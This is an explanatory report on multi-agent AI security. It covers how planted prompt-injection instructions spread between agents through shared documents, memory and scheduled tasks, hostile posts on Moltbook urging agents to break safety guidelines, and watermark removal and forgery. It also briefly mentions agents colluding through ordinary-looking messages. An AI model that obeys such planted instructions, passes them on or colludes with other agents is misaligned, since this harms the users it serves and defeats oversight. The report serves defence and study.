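A malicious instruction can spread between agents through shared documents, even if the agents never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households in which each person's assistant had its own private memory and was connected to the others only through documents their users shared. A poisoned report planted an instruction in one assistant's memory. That assistant later wrote it into a new document, which a colleague's assistant read. In the larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants and travelled up to eight hops.

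However, the main experiments made the attack considerably easier by letting hijacked assistants send the documents they wrote to the attacker's web service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instruction. When assistants had to reproduce the instruction from memory, it degraded with every hop. The high figures therefore apply to assistants that are allowed to send documents to any outside address. Blocking unapproved addresses would stop this version of the attack, but such blocks can fail, as happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

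### When an outbreak grows

A simple calculation shows when spread becomes dangerous:

new cases per hijacked agent = agents it reaches × share that comply and pass the instruction on

If each hijacked agent reaches 8 others and 10 percent of them comply, each hijacked agent leads to 0.8 new ones on average. The outbreak tends to die out, after an average of five hijacked agents including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each reaches 20 others at the same compliance rate, each leads to 2 new ones on average, and the total can grow from 1 to 63 in five rounds. About 18 percent of these outbreaks would still die out early because too few of the first agents reached complied.

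The company can stay below the threshold of one new case per hijacked agent without having agents that resist every attack. With 20 contacts per agent, it would have to get compliance below 5 percent. If compliance were 10 percent, it would have to limit each agent to fewer than 10 contacts.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues used a more detailed version to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per round, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new cases per hijacked agent in the first round, depending on the model. The forecast depends heavily on the number of contacts, which, unlike the success rates, did not come from their tests.

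The simple calculation ignores several things that can change the result:

- A hijacked agent may try again. Three independent attempts at 10 percent give a 27 percent chance of success, so even with 8 contacts each case would cause about 2.2 new ones.
- Contacts overlap. In a small company, a newly hijacked agent mostly meets agents that have already read the instruction, so growth slows.
- Agents running on the same model tend to respond alike. An average of 10 percent could mean that one text works on almost every copy and nine others work on none.
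- Instructions change as agents rewrite them, so compliance may fall with each hop.
- Some agents have far more contacts than others. An outbreak that reaches an orchestrator early can spread quickly even if the average agent has few contacts.

### Network shape and shared memory

Epidemiologists have a formula that takes the pattern of contacts into account. Let β be the chance that a hijacked agent passes the instruction to a given neighbour in one round, and δ the chance that a hijacked agent recovers in that round. As *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) sets out, the outbreak dies away if

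β ÷ δ < 1 ÷ λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents are neighbours. This number rises as agents have more links, and also when the links are concentrated on a few agents. For ten agents, it works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Links | λ | Threshold for β ÷ δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 45 | 9 | 0.11 |
| One orchestrator linked to nine agents | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
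| A ring, with two neighbours each | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |

Suppose that in each round an instruction has a 5 percent chance of crossing each link, and staff clean 20 percent of hijacked agents. The ratio of these rates is 0.25, so the outbreak could persist in the fully connected group but should die out in the other two. The orchestrator arrangement has a lower threshold than the ring, despite having one fewer link, because a hijacked orchestrator can reach every other agent directly. The formula treats all links alike and describes average behaviour, so it is better for comparing layouts than for forecasting what ten particular agents will do.

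Shared memory adds links that a diagram of messages does not show. If all ten agents read and write the same notes, each can influence every other, and the orchestrator arrangement becomes almost fully connected.

An instruction stored in memory also has more chances to work. A message sent to three agents is read three times, while a note that ten agents each consult once a day is read 300 times in a month. If agents follow the note on only 1 percent of readings, the expected number of failures is still three, and they may happen long after the agent that wrote the note was cleaned or switched off.

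In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe a dangerous pattern in which an agent saves text influenced by an outsider, software later loads that text back into a model's context, and the model takes a high-risk action. In three open-source agent frameworks, they found 31 files or other stores that an agent could change and that the software later fed back to a model. Some held scheduled tasks, which the software loaded without anyone asking. They report spreading an instruction over three hops between different frameworks. They do not publish detailed success rates, so their work shows that such spread is possible but not how likely it is.

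An instruction saved in an agent's configuration can last indefinitely. Zhang, Wei and colleagues restarted hijacked agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the instruction was still there after every restart. No agent removed it unprompted.

### Moltbook's hostile posts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Many of the agents people connected to it ran on OpenClaw and had access to their owners' files and accounts. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that a scheduled task told these agents to fetch and respond to new posts, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. Anyone who could post could therefore put text in front of many privileged agents. An agent could also copy a hostile post into its own list of scheduled tasks and would then follow the post's instructions repeatedly.

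*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days in which 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Pattern-matching software flagged 15,915 apparent attacks. It classed 61.5 percent as API injection (text aimed at software interfaces), 31.9 percent as social engineering and 3.7 percent as prompt injection.

This split is less informative than it looks because its categories overlap. Much of the social engineering consisted of essays about "awakening" that urged agents to question or break their safety guidelines. Under the definition used here, a post that gets an agent to do this is also prompt injection, in a different style. The 3.7 percent covers the more recognisable wording, so a filter trained on that wording would miss most attempts to steer the agents.

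Zhang, Mei and colleagues also conclude that social engineering works better than prompt injection, partly because attack posts received six times the average score of ordinary ones. Scores are poor evidence of this. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the study, and another post described a flaw in the voting system. Even if every apparent attack was a separate post, the four highest-scoring posts account for more than half of the points that attack posts received. A high score also doesn't show that any agent obeyed the post.

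A later study used a stricter definition. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, had a language model classify 228,684 posts from 17 days:

| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as false authority or appeals to fear | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams or theft of credentials | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful but not assigned to a category | 513 | 0.22% |

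The 18.28 percent total is often a poor guide to security risk, because most of these posts were rude or manipulative but contained no technical attack. 10a Labs also warns that the manipulative category may be too broad. The malicious category is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed its posts. The malicious posts were attempts to get agents to install untrusted skills, run commands on their owners' machines, reveal keys or send their model traffic through a stranger's server. Many appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and automation, so an agent could not avoid them by staying out of suspicious forums.

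A few accounts produced much of the hostile material, so a count of harmful posts overstates the number of attackers. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the classifier marked all of them as harmful, they make up about 17 percent of the harmful posts in the study.

### Exposed credentials and unconfirmed compromises

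Moltbook's most serious known security failure was an ordinary database mistake. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's data without logging in. The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's, so the mistake also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk.

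With the tokens, an attacker could have posted as any agent on the site. An attacker could also have edited existing posts to plant instructions under names that other agents had reason to trust. Wiz confirmed this by changing a post. Its researchers contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January. The site's first repair protected the sensitive records but left posts open to editing for another hour and a quarter. The site closed the last gap just over three hours after the researchers made contact.

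None of these studies confirms that a hostile post took control of an agent. 10a Labs says it measured exposure, not compromise. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* found posts designed to make agents with cryptocurrency wallets transfer money, and agents warning others about those posts, but did not verify that any transfer took place. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9 percent of replies to attacks as compliant and 7.5 percent as defensive, but an agent that agrees to do something in a reply may not have done it.

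Researchers reading a public website cannot see most of the agent-side evidence needed to confirm a compromise. Moltbook therefore shows that agents routinely met hostile instructions, but not how many followed them. Doubts about whether agents or people wrote the posts also complicate the evidence.

### Weaknesses in messages between agents

Moltbook was an open forum, but companies can also connect agents directly through A2A. Suppose an outside agency's agent sends the recruiting company a correctly signed message saying that a candidate has passed a background check. The signature identifies the sender but does not show whether the claim came from the agency's staff or from the candidate's own CV.

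Yang and colleagues identify loss of context as a weakness of communication between agents. Each message may be valid by itself, but agents that summarise or delegate can leave out where the information came from, what task it was meant for and who authorised it. A company can reduce the problem by requiring each message to carry the original source and purpose in separate fields, which software copies from one message to the next without a model rewriting them.

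Other attacks target the connection between agents. Yang and colleagues review studies in which attackers intercepted or rewrote messages without compromising the agents at either end. Encryption and signatures can prevent this if the company also protects the keys and the service that routes messages. A2ASecBench, a test suite in the same review, covers attacks at different stages of the A2A exchange, including the early discovery stage, when an agent advertises its abilities to potential partners. A dishonest agent could exaggerate its abilities to attract confidential work, or plant an instruction in its description as a malicious tool developer would.

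### When agreement is misleading

Some companies try to catch errors by asking several agents to check the same thing. Suppose five agents each verify a candidate's licence, each is wrong 10 percent of the time and the company follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three agents are:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

If all five checkers rely on one register, and an attacker has poisoned 10 percent of its entries, they will all make the same errors. The majority is then wrong 10 percent of the time, so four of the checkers add work but no accuracy. If only half of each checker's errors come from a shared source, the majority is still wrong about 5 percent of the time.

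Yang and colleagues point out that a shared model, prompt or search tool can have the same effect as a shared source. They also cite research in which individually true reports led a group to a false conclusion. Agents can collude through messages that look ordinary to an observer, so harmless wording does not prove that their judgments are independent.

A company can test whether its checkers depend on the same evidence by inserting a false entry in one source and counting how many of them change their answer. If all five do, they amount to a single check. The company can fix this by giving them different evidence, such as the licensing body's register for one and a direct inquiry to the employer for another. Using five different models would help less if they all read the same forged certificate.

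### The Byzantine bound and open membership

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach agreement when some members lie. A "Byzantine" member may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. The classical guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the members are faulty:

f < n ÷ 3

where f is the number of faulty members and n the size of the group. Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty ones but not three.

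The reason is that any two sets of agents large enough to decide must share an honest agent. With two possible faults among seven agents, the group must be able to decide after hearing from only five, because the other two may never answer. Any two sets of five share at least three agents. At most two of those are faulty, so at least one honest agent belongs to both sets and prevents them from reaching different decisions. With three possible faults, the group must be able to decide after hearing from only four. Two sets of four may share only one agent, and if that agent lies to both sets, they can reach different decisions.

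The bound guarantees that honest members agree with each other if they also follow a suitable protocol, but not that they are right. Five honest agents that read the same poisoned register can agree on a false answer. A planted instruction that works on one model could also make every agent running on that model faulty at once, which would break the bound.

Open membership undermines the bound further because an attacker can add members. A group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones. If the attacker registers one more, four of eleven are faulty and the guarantee no longer applies. On Moltbook, Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and the platform didn't limit how fast someone could register more. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or shared naming patterns, among 13.7 percent of the agents they studied.

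A group that lets outsiders join should therefore give one vote to each verified organisation or person, instead of one to each agent. If an outside agency connects 50 agents to the recruiting company's system, those agents should share one vote. Someone must check identities before admitting anyone and decide what happens to an agency's past votes if the agency turns out to be dishonest.

### Controls tested against a spreading instruction

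Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested several controls on four of their models. The table shows how often the target saved the instruction, carried out the attacker's action and passed the instruction on.

| Control | Saved it | Carried out the action | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting which commands an agent could run stopped the attacker's action but hardly affected the spread. Agents that appeared harmless could still infect others, so a company that measured only damage would have wrongly concluded that the control had solved the problem.

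The sandbox worked because it discarded the agent's changes to its files, including the planted instruction, at the end of each session. This is good evidence that sandboxing works against attacks that need to save something. It would not prevent an agent from repeating a sentence during the same session, and Irregular notes that a sandboxed agent with powerful credentials can still misuse them. An agent that loses every change also cannot keep legitimate notes or settings unless the company provides another way to save them.

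Warnings in the agents' standing instructions helped less. The most specific warning reduced the overall success rate from 65 to 37 percent, while general advice to be careful reduced it only to 55 percent. Warnings are easy to add and worth having, but the model may still follow the planted text.

Few people seem to use the stronger controls. Of 82 public OpenClaw configuration files, three put limits on commands and none turned on the sandbox. These files may not represent private deployments, which probably include systems that are managed more carefully.

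### Comparing five ways to contain spread

A company can also change how its agents are connected. The main choices have different costs, and researchers have tested few of them separately:

| Remedy | What it does | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | Reduces how many agents each one can reach | Mathematical models and simulations | Slower work and more reliance on central agents |
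| Fixed message formats | Leaves little room for planted sentences | Sound mechanism; tests mostly of combined defences | Agents cannot pass on explanations |
| Authenticated senders | Keeps out impostors and shows who sent what | Strong against forgery, weak against hijacked members | Managing keys and identities |
| Separate memories | Stops one note from reaching every agent | Simulations show spread through shared documents anyway | Repeated work and lost knowledge |
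| Quarantine | Removes hijacked agents from the network | Projections show that speed and coverage matter | Interrupted work and false alarms |

Removing connections is the most direct way to get below the threshold. In the projection by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, an outbreak died out when each agent had contact with only one other per round and staff cleaned half of the hijacked agents each round, but it persisted when each agent had two contacts. In the recruiting system, the notification agent does not need to receive messages directly from the database agent, so removing that link would not disrupt the system. Removing the orchestrator's links would stop the system from working, so the orchestrator needs the strictest checks on what it reads.

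Fixed formats suit connections that the company cannot remove. The database agent could report only an applicant's number, a score from 1 to 5 and whether the applicant has a licence. None of these fields can hold a sentence, so the format also prevents boundary laundering. The values can still be false, and adding a free-text "comments" field would make laundering possible again. Zha and Wang's defence includes restricted memory formats, protected configuration files and reduced permissions after an agent reads outside text. They report that the combination blocked every attack they had demonstrated. Their result does not show how much the formats contributed, and their proof holds only if the software labels outside text correctly.

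Authentication is essential for deciding who may join and for tracing messages later, but it does little to stop a compromise from spreading, because a hijacked agent signs its messages with its own valid key. Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that 29 of 36 saved user configurations required authentication to connect, but this would not have stopped their attack, which came through channels the agent was already using. The tokens exposed at Moltbook would also have let an attacker pass any check that relied on them.

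Separate memories limit how far a false note can spread, and they make cleaning easier because staff have fewer places to search. But they are not sufficient. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all the assistants had private memories and still infected one another through documents. A company that separates memories should therefore treat documents from another team's agent as untrusted data, just as it treats cover letters. It should also expect some duplicated work, because screening agents that cannot share what they learn about an agency will each have to check it.

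Quarantine works best when it is fast. If each newly hijacked agent hijacks two others in the next round, disconnecting all of them after two rounds leaves seven agents to clean, while waiting until the fifth leaves 63. Cleaning them gradually may not work, because hijacked agents that are still connected can reinfect the clean ones. In the projection with five contacts per round, cleaning half of the hijacked agents every round still left 37 to 58 percent hijacked in the long run. The company should therefore pause the affected connections first and then clean the agents together.

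Pausing agents also carries risks. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate per agent per day would suspend about one healthy agent daily in a group of 100, and an attacker could trigger alarms to stop the company's work. To limit the disruption, the company can first block a suspected agent's outgoing messages and writes to shared memory, while letting it continue to read and draft. Staff can then decide whether to shut it down. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment. After the spread stops, copied instructions remain in notes, documents and sub-agents, and any one of them can restart it when the connections reopen.

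## Mark generated content so that its origin can be checked

Cleaning up after an outbreak means deciding where each suspicious text came from. Suppose a candidate's record contains a note that an agency has checked her references. A recruiter may have written it, or the database agent, or the agency's own agent, or the candidate with a chatbot's help. People often say they want such text to be "traceable", but the word covers four separate questions:

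- Did a model produce this?
- Which model?
- Which agent was using the model?
- For whom was the agent working?

Three kinds of evidence can help show where content came from. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that software places in generated content for a detector to recognise later. Signed metadata is cryptographically signed information about a file's origin that accompanies the file. The provider (the company that runs the model) can also log the model's outputs, or store a fingerprint of each output (a short code computed from it) and search for matches later.

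| Question | Watermark | Signed metadata | Provider's logs or fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a model involved? | Yes, if the text is long enough and nobody has changed it much | Yes, while the metadata stays attached | Yes, if the provider kept a record that still matches |
| Which model? | The owner of the key; the exact model only if each has its own key | Yes, if the signer recorded it | Yes |
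| Which agent? | No | Only if the agent's software recorded it | Only if the customer's software sent an identifier |
| For whom? | Not normally | Only if the signer recorded it | The account that made the request |

The account in the last row may provide little information. If the recruiting company runs all its agents on one account, the provider sees the same name whether a recruiter or a planted sentence caused the request. Answering the last two questions therefore depends mainly on agent credentials and the company's own records of what its agents did.

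### How a text watermark works

At many points in a sentence, a model could continue with any of several tokens that are about equally good. A text watermark influences the choice among them. In the "green-list" design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, it works like this:

1. Before each new token, software combines the last few tokens with a secret key. The result determines which tokens in the vocabulary count as favoured at this position. The favoured share is γ, for example 25 percent.
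2. The software makes every favoured token somewhat more likely. Multiplying their weights by about 2.5 raises their combined probability from 25 to 45 percent, if the model had no preference for or against them.
3. The software picks a token as usual and repeats the process with a new list.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the favoured tokens. It needs neither the model nor the original prompt.
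5. The detector compares the count with what chance would produce.

The comparison uses the formula

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of favoured tokens and T the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 favoured ones. If the detector counts 90, then z = 40 ÷ √37.5, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would reach that count by chance. In a message of 16 tokens, the same proportion gives a z of only about 1.8. A company that flagged every message of that length with seven or more favoured tokens would wrongly flag about 8 percent of the unmarked ones.

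A detector might require a z-score of 4, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If 45 percent of a text's tokens are favoured, it needs about 75 tokens to reach that score, and many messages between agents are shorter than that.

Code and tool calls are harder still to mark because they leave the model few choices. A call to send an email has to use the tool's exact name, the right brackets and the correct address. If the model gives one token a probability of 99.9 percent, multiplying the weights of its rivals by 2.5 still leaves it above 99.7 percent. If only one token in five is free to vary, the share of favoured tokens rises from 25 to just 29 percent, and the detector needs almost 1,900 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

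### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament instead of changing the probabilities directly. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's distribution, so a likely token may be drawn more than once. A function based on the secret key and the recent text gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. The winners get new scores and compete again until one token remains.

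With two candidates and one round, the winner scores 0 only if both candidates do. If they are different tokens with independent scores, the winner scores 1 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unmarked text. A detector tests for this surplus. When the model is almost certain of the next token, both candidates are usually the same and the round adds no signal, so SynthID-Text also works less well on code and tool calls.

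Its advantage is that each token's probability, averaged over possible keys, equals the one the model gave it. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on marking agents, therefore classes it as a distribution-preserving design. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has put SynthID into the systems that run Gemini and released the text version as open-source software.

Other providers now mark text too. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says its watermark can be used to determine how likely it is that Claude was involved, and that it has no practical effect on quality. In October, OpenAI presented textGrain, which also uses a secret key to steer word choice, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

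### Signed metadata

Images, audio and video can carry a record of their origin inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes an image writes a manifest, which can list the tool, the time and any edits. It adds a hash of the image to the manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. A viewer's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash to see whether anyone has altered the image.

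A C2PA record can hold far more detail than a watermark, including an agent's name if the software supplies it. But anyone can remove the record without leaving a sign that it was there. It can also be lost by accident, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. Hidden watermarks in the image can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new EU rules. OpenAI therefore uses both a C2PA record in the file and a SynthID watermark in the pixels.

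Plain text copied into an email or a database field cannot carry such a record. Anthropic adds C2PA data to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPG images, but marks ordinary text only with the watermark.

### Removal, false accusations and forgery

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark. In OpenAI's own tests, as Clubic reports them, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 95 percent of passages of 400 tokens and about 80 percent of passages half as long. Another of the tests measured the effect of synonyms:

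| Share of words replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The green-list arithmetic helps explain why small changes weaken detection so much. If each list depends on the previous four tokens, changing one token spoils the check at five positions. If someone changes 10 percent of the tokens at random, 59 percent of positions (0.9⁵) keep their signal, and the z of 6.5 in the earlier example falls to about 3.9. Changing 25 percent leaves 24 percent of positions intact and a z of about 1.6. OpenAI's system may work differently, but its detection rates fall in a similar way.

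Translation or heavy paraphrasing can remove a watermark completely, and someone can generate text with a model that doesn't add one. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text, as CyberInsider points out.

A detected mark also does not prove that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic warns that a detected watermark shows only that the text passed through Claude. If a person writes an article and asks Claude only to proofread or translate it, the result can still carry Claude's mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to tidy up a press release that people drafted.

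Using a marked model to correct human writing could cause more false accusations than chance does. A detector with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 cover letters written without a model. But if a fifth of applicants wrote their own letters and had a model that marks its output correct the grammar, the detector could correctly find a mark in thousands of letters that people wrote. A company that rejected those letters would mostly punish applicants for having their grammar corrected, while applicants who had a model write the whole letter and then reworded it would pass.

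The simplest forgery exploits the same weakness by having a marked model lightly rewrite a human text so that it looks machine-made. An attacker can also change the meaning of a marked text without losing the mark. Suppose the notification agent sends a 200-token email with 90 favoured tokens, and someone adds a 20-token sentence saying that the applicant is too old for the job. The addition contains about five favoured tokens by chance, so z falls only from 6.5 to 6.2. The detector would still report a strong match, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the agent wrote the discriminatory sentence.

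### Marking what an agent does

Some researchers want to mark an agent's decisions instead of its words. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's record mixes the model's own tokens with tool results that the model did not write, which dilutes the signal of a watermark in the text. Most of that signal disappears when the model's decision becomes a short command such as "send_email".

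The paper describes two earlier designs. In Agent Guide, the model assigns probabilities to a short list of possible behaviours at each step, and software uses a key to favour some of them. AgentWM favours some sequences of tool calls over others that achieve the same result. For example, the database agent might look up the job description before or after the list of applicants. If a key determines which order the agent favours, someone with the key and a long enough record of the agent's actions can test whether it does.

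The test is the same as for text, with choices in place of tokens. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two equivalent routes and takes the favoured one 70 percent of the time, the detector needs about 100 choices to reach a z of 4 with γ = 0.5. This might be enough to show that a competitor has copied an agent, but it will rarely identify who took one particular action.

The marked choices also have to be harmless. Favouring one order of searches over another doesn't harm the recruiting company, but a key that made the agent slightly more likely to reject an applicant would be indefensible. Agent Guide shifts the probabilities of the behaviours themselves, so its user would have to check the list of behaviours carefully.

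Behavioural watermarks can also be forged. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (October 2026) discloses a forgery attack and a defence that uses a secret key. In the main setting tested, the defence increases the effort needed for forgery by orders of magnitude, but it does not stop attacks that copy marked behaviour. The paper treats watermarks as provenance signals and explicitly not as a means of authentication. A company that needs to know which agent changed an applicant's status should therefore check the credential and the log entry for that action.

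### Who was writing on Moltbook?

Moltbook shows how hard the four questions are to answer when a platform has no reliable way to check any of the answers. It presented itself as a network for AI agents only, and its posts about machine consciousness and hostility to humans drew worldwide attention. It was unclear, however, whether agents had written those posts on their own initiative.

A human could easily pose as an agent on Moltbook. In *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company Tenable describes building a command-line tool that posted, commented and voted through the same interface as the agents. No one seemed to notice. The researcher concluded that there was no easy way to tell what share of accounts were real agents, people posing as agents or spam bots. The access tokens exposed in Moltbook's database made impersonation even easier.

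Even genuine agents followed human directions to varying degrees. *When Agents Talk* explains that people write the configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A post about overthrowing humanity could therefore be the agent's own continuation of a conversation, or the result of a personality its owner wrote, or text its owner dictated. A text watermark would look the same in all three cases, so it would not reveal whose idea the post was.

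Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the cases by timing. Because OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, one left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.1, 9, 0.2, 10 and 0.7 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

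The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts could be classified:

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Timing alone linked three of the themes to human influence: consciousness, a joke religion about crustaceans, and cryptocurrency. Li added hostility to humans as a fourth because it became seven times rarer after Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and restarted. The first account to post on that theme had an unclear CoV of 0.88, and the drop is weak evidence, since a theme can become less popular without anyone having directed it.

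More seriously, over four-fifths of the accounts posted too little for the method to classify, so the percentages don't describe Moltbook as a whole. Irregular timing can come from a faulty connection, or from an agent that posts only when something in its feed prompts it to, rather than from human control. Posts under human control can also be regular, because an owner can write an advertisement once and have an agent repeat it every four hours.

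Li found that the timing was not associated with two other possible signs of human influence, promotional content and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li sees this as evidence that the three signals capture different things, but it also means that neither of the others confirms the classification. That leaves the shutdown as the main test, and Li's two explanations of it conflict. In the first, the restart forced every agent to log in again, so accounts under active human control returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing. In the second, autonomous agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before human-operated ones, which supposedly explains why 47.9 percent of accounts looked autonomous over the next three days. Both figures could still be correct, since they cover different periods. Short periods also tend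 to make accounts look more regular than they are, as Li found when a longer window lowered the autonomous share.

Li's evidence is stronger on coordination than on autonomy. Four accounts produced about 32 percent of the comments in an earlier part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This makes common control likely, though the comments were more varied than usual and may have come from several operators. The accounts were highly automated, but that doesn't make them autonomous, because someone probably set them to flood the site.

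*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. One account in that study published 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the researchers did not verify that every account was non-human. They limit their conclusions to text that looked agent-like under their coding rules. Most claims about what agents do on Moltbook need the same qualification.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

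The European Union now requires marking by law. Article 50 of its AI Act places different duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally:

- Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must mark generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, and make the marks detectable.
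- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A later amendment delayed the requirement to mark output until 2 December for generative systems that were already on the market. The delay did not apply to visible labels or to the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

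The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show that their own methods are equally adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains the main technical terms. Where no single technique is good enough, a provider must use at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs none. Logging and fingerprinting are optional.

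The 200-token threshold is fairly sound statistically, since a short text gives a detector little to count. Among texts that must be marked, detectors miss the shortest most often. At OpenAI's detection rate of about 80 percent, a detector would miss about one in five texts of that length, even if nobody had edited them.

Signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Otherwise, someone with a suspicious document would have to try Google's detector, then Anthropic's, then OpenAI's. Providers can meet this requirement with a common interface that passes each query to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable.

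### What the rules mean for agents

In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50 that address agents directly. An agent that may interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. This disclosure goes further than any watermark because it covers whom the agent works for. The guidelines suggest that digital identity wallets could let an agent prove its identity and authority, which would be more reliable than the model's own statement.

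The marking duty is narrower. It applies when an agent produces text, images, audio or video for people to perceive. It does not apply to reasoning steps, web requests, source code or messages that pass only between machines. In the recruiting system, the guidelines and the Code would work out roughly like this:

| Output | Is a machine-readable mark necessary? |
|---|---|
| A 400-token comparison of applicants for the recruiter | Yes |
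| A 60-token email to an applicant | The Code requires no watermark at this length |
| The database agent's report to the orchestrator | No, as long as no person reads it |
| A database query | No |
| A change to an applicant's status | No |

An agent that corresponds with an applicant must say that it is an AI, even if its emails are too short to watermark. The company can omit this disclosure if a recruiter is the applicant's real correspondent and properly reviews and sends each message. Giving a recruiter the option to step in is not enough.

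These exemptions make sense for a law meant to protect people from deception, but they cover most of the text that matters when one agent compromises another. The planted request for salary offers could pass between all three recruiting agents without any message needing a mark. If the orchestrator later copies the database agent's report into an email, the recipient receives text that was exempt when it was written. Some providers will mark exempt text anyway. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark works the same way on the developer interface as in the chat application, so it doesn't depend on who will read the text. But even a marked message would show only that Claude was involved, which the company running the agents already knew.

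### Compliance after 2 December

Clubic lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta among the Code's signatories. Their text watermarks differ in coverage. Anthropic marks text from all Claude models released since 2 August, worldwide, and Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that users can't switch the mark off. But on the day the deadline for older systems expired, Clubic reported that Anthropic was still preparing to mark the output of its older models. OpenAI switched on textGrain in November, but only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. A European company may therefore receive unmarked text that ChatGPT generated for a user outside the EU.

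OpenAI's detector may fall short of what the Commission expects. The guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content, so marking alone isn't enough. OpenAI gives access only to researchers and specialist organisations that it approves case by case, so an applicant couldn't use the detector to check an email. Under the Code, detectors should also be free in principle.

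The guidelines are not binding, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. Breaking the law can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

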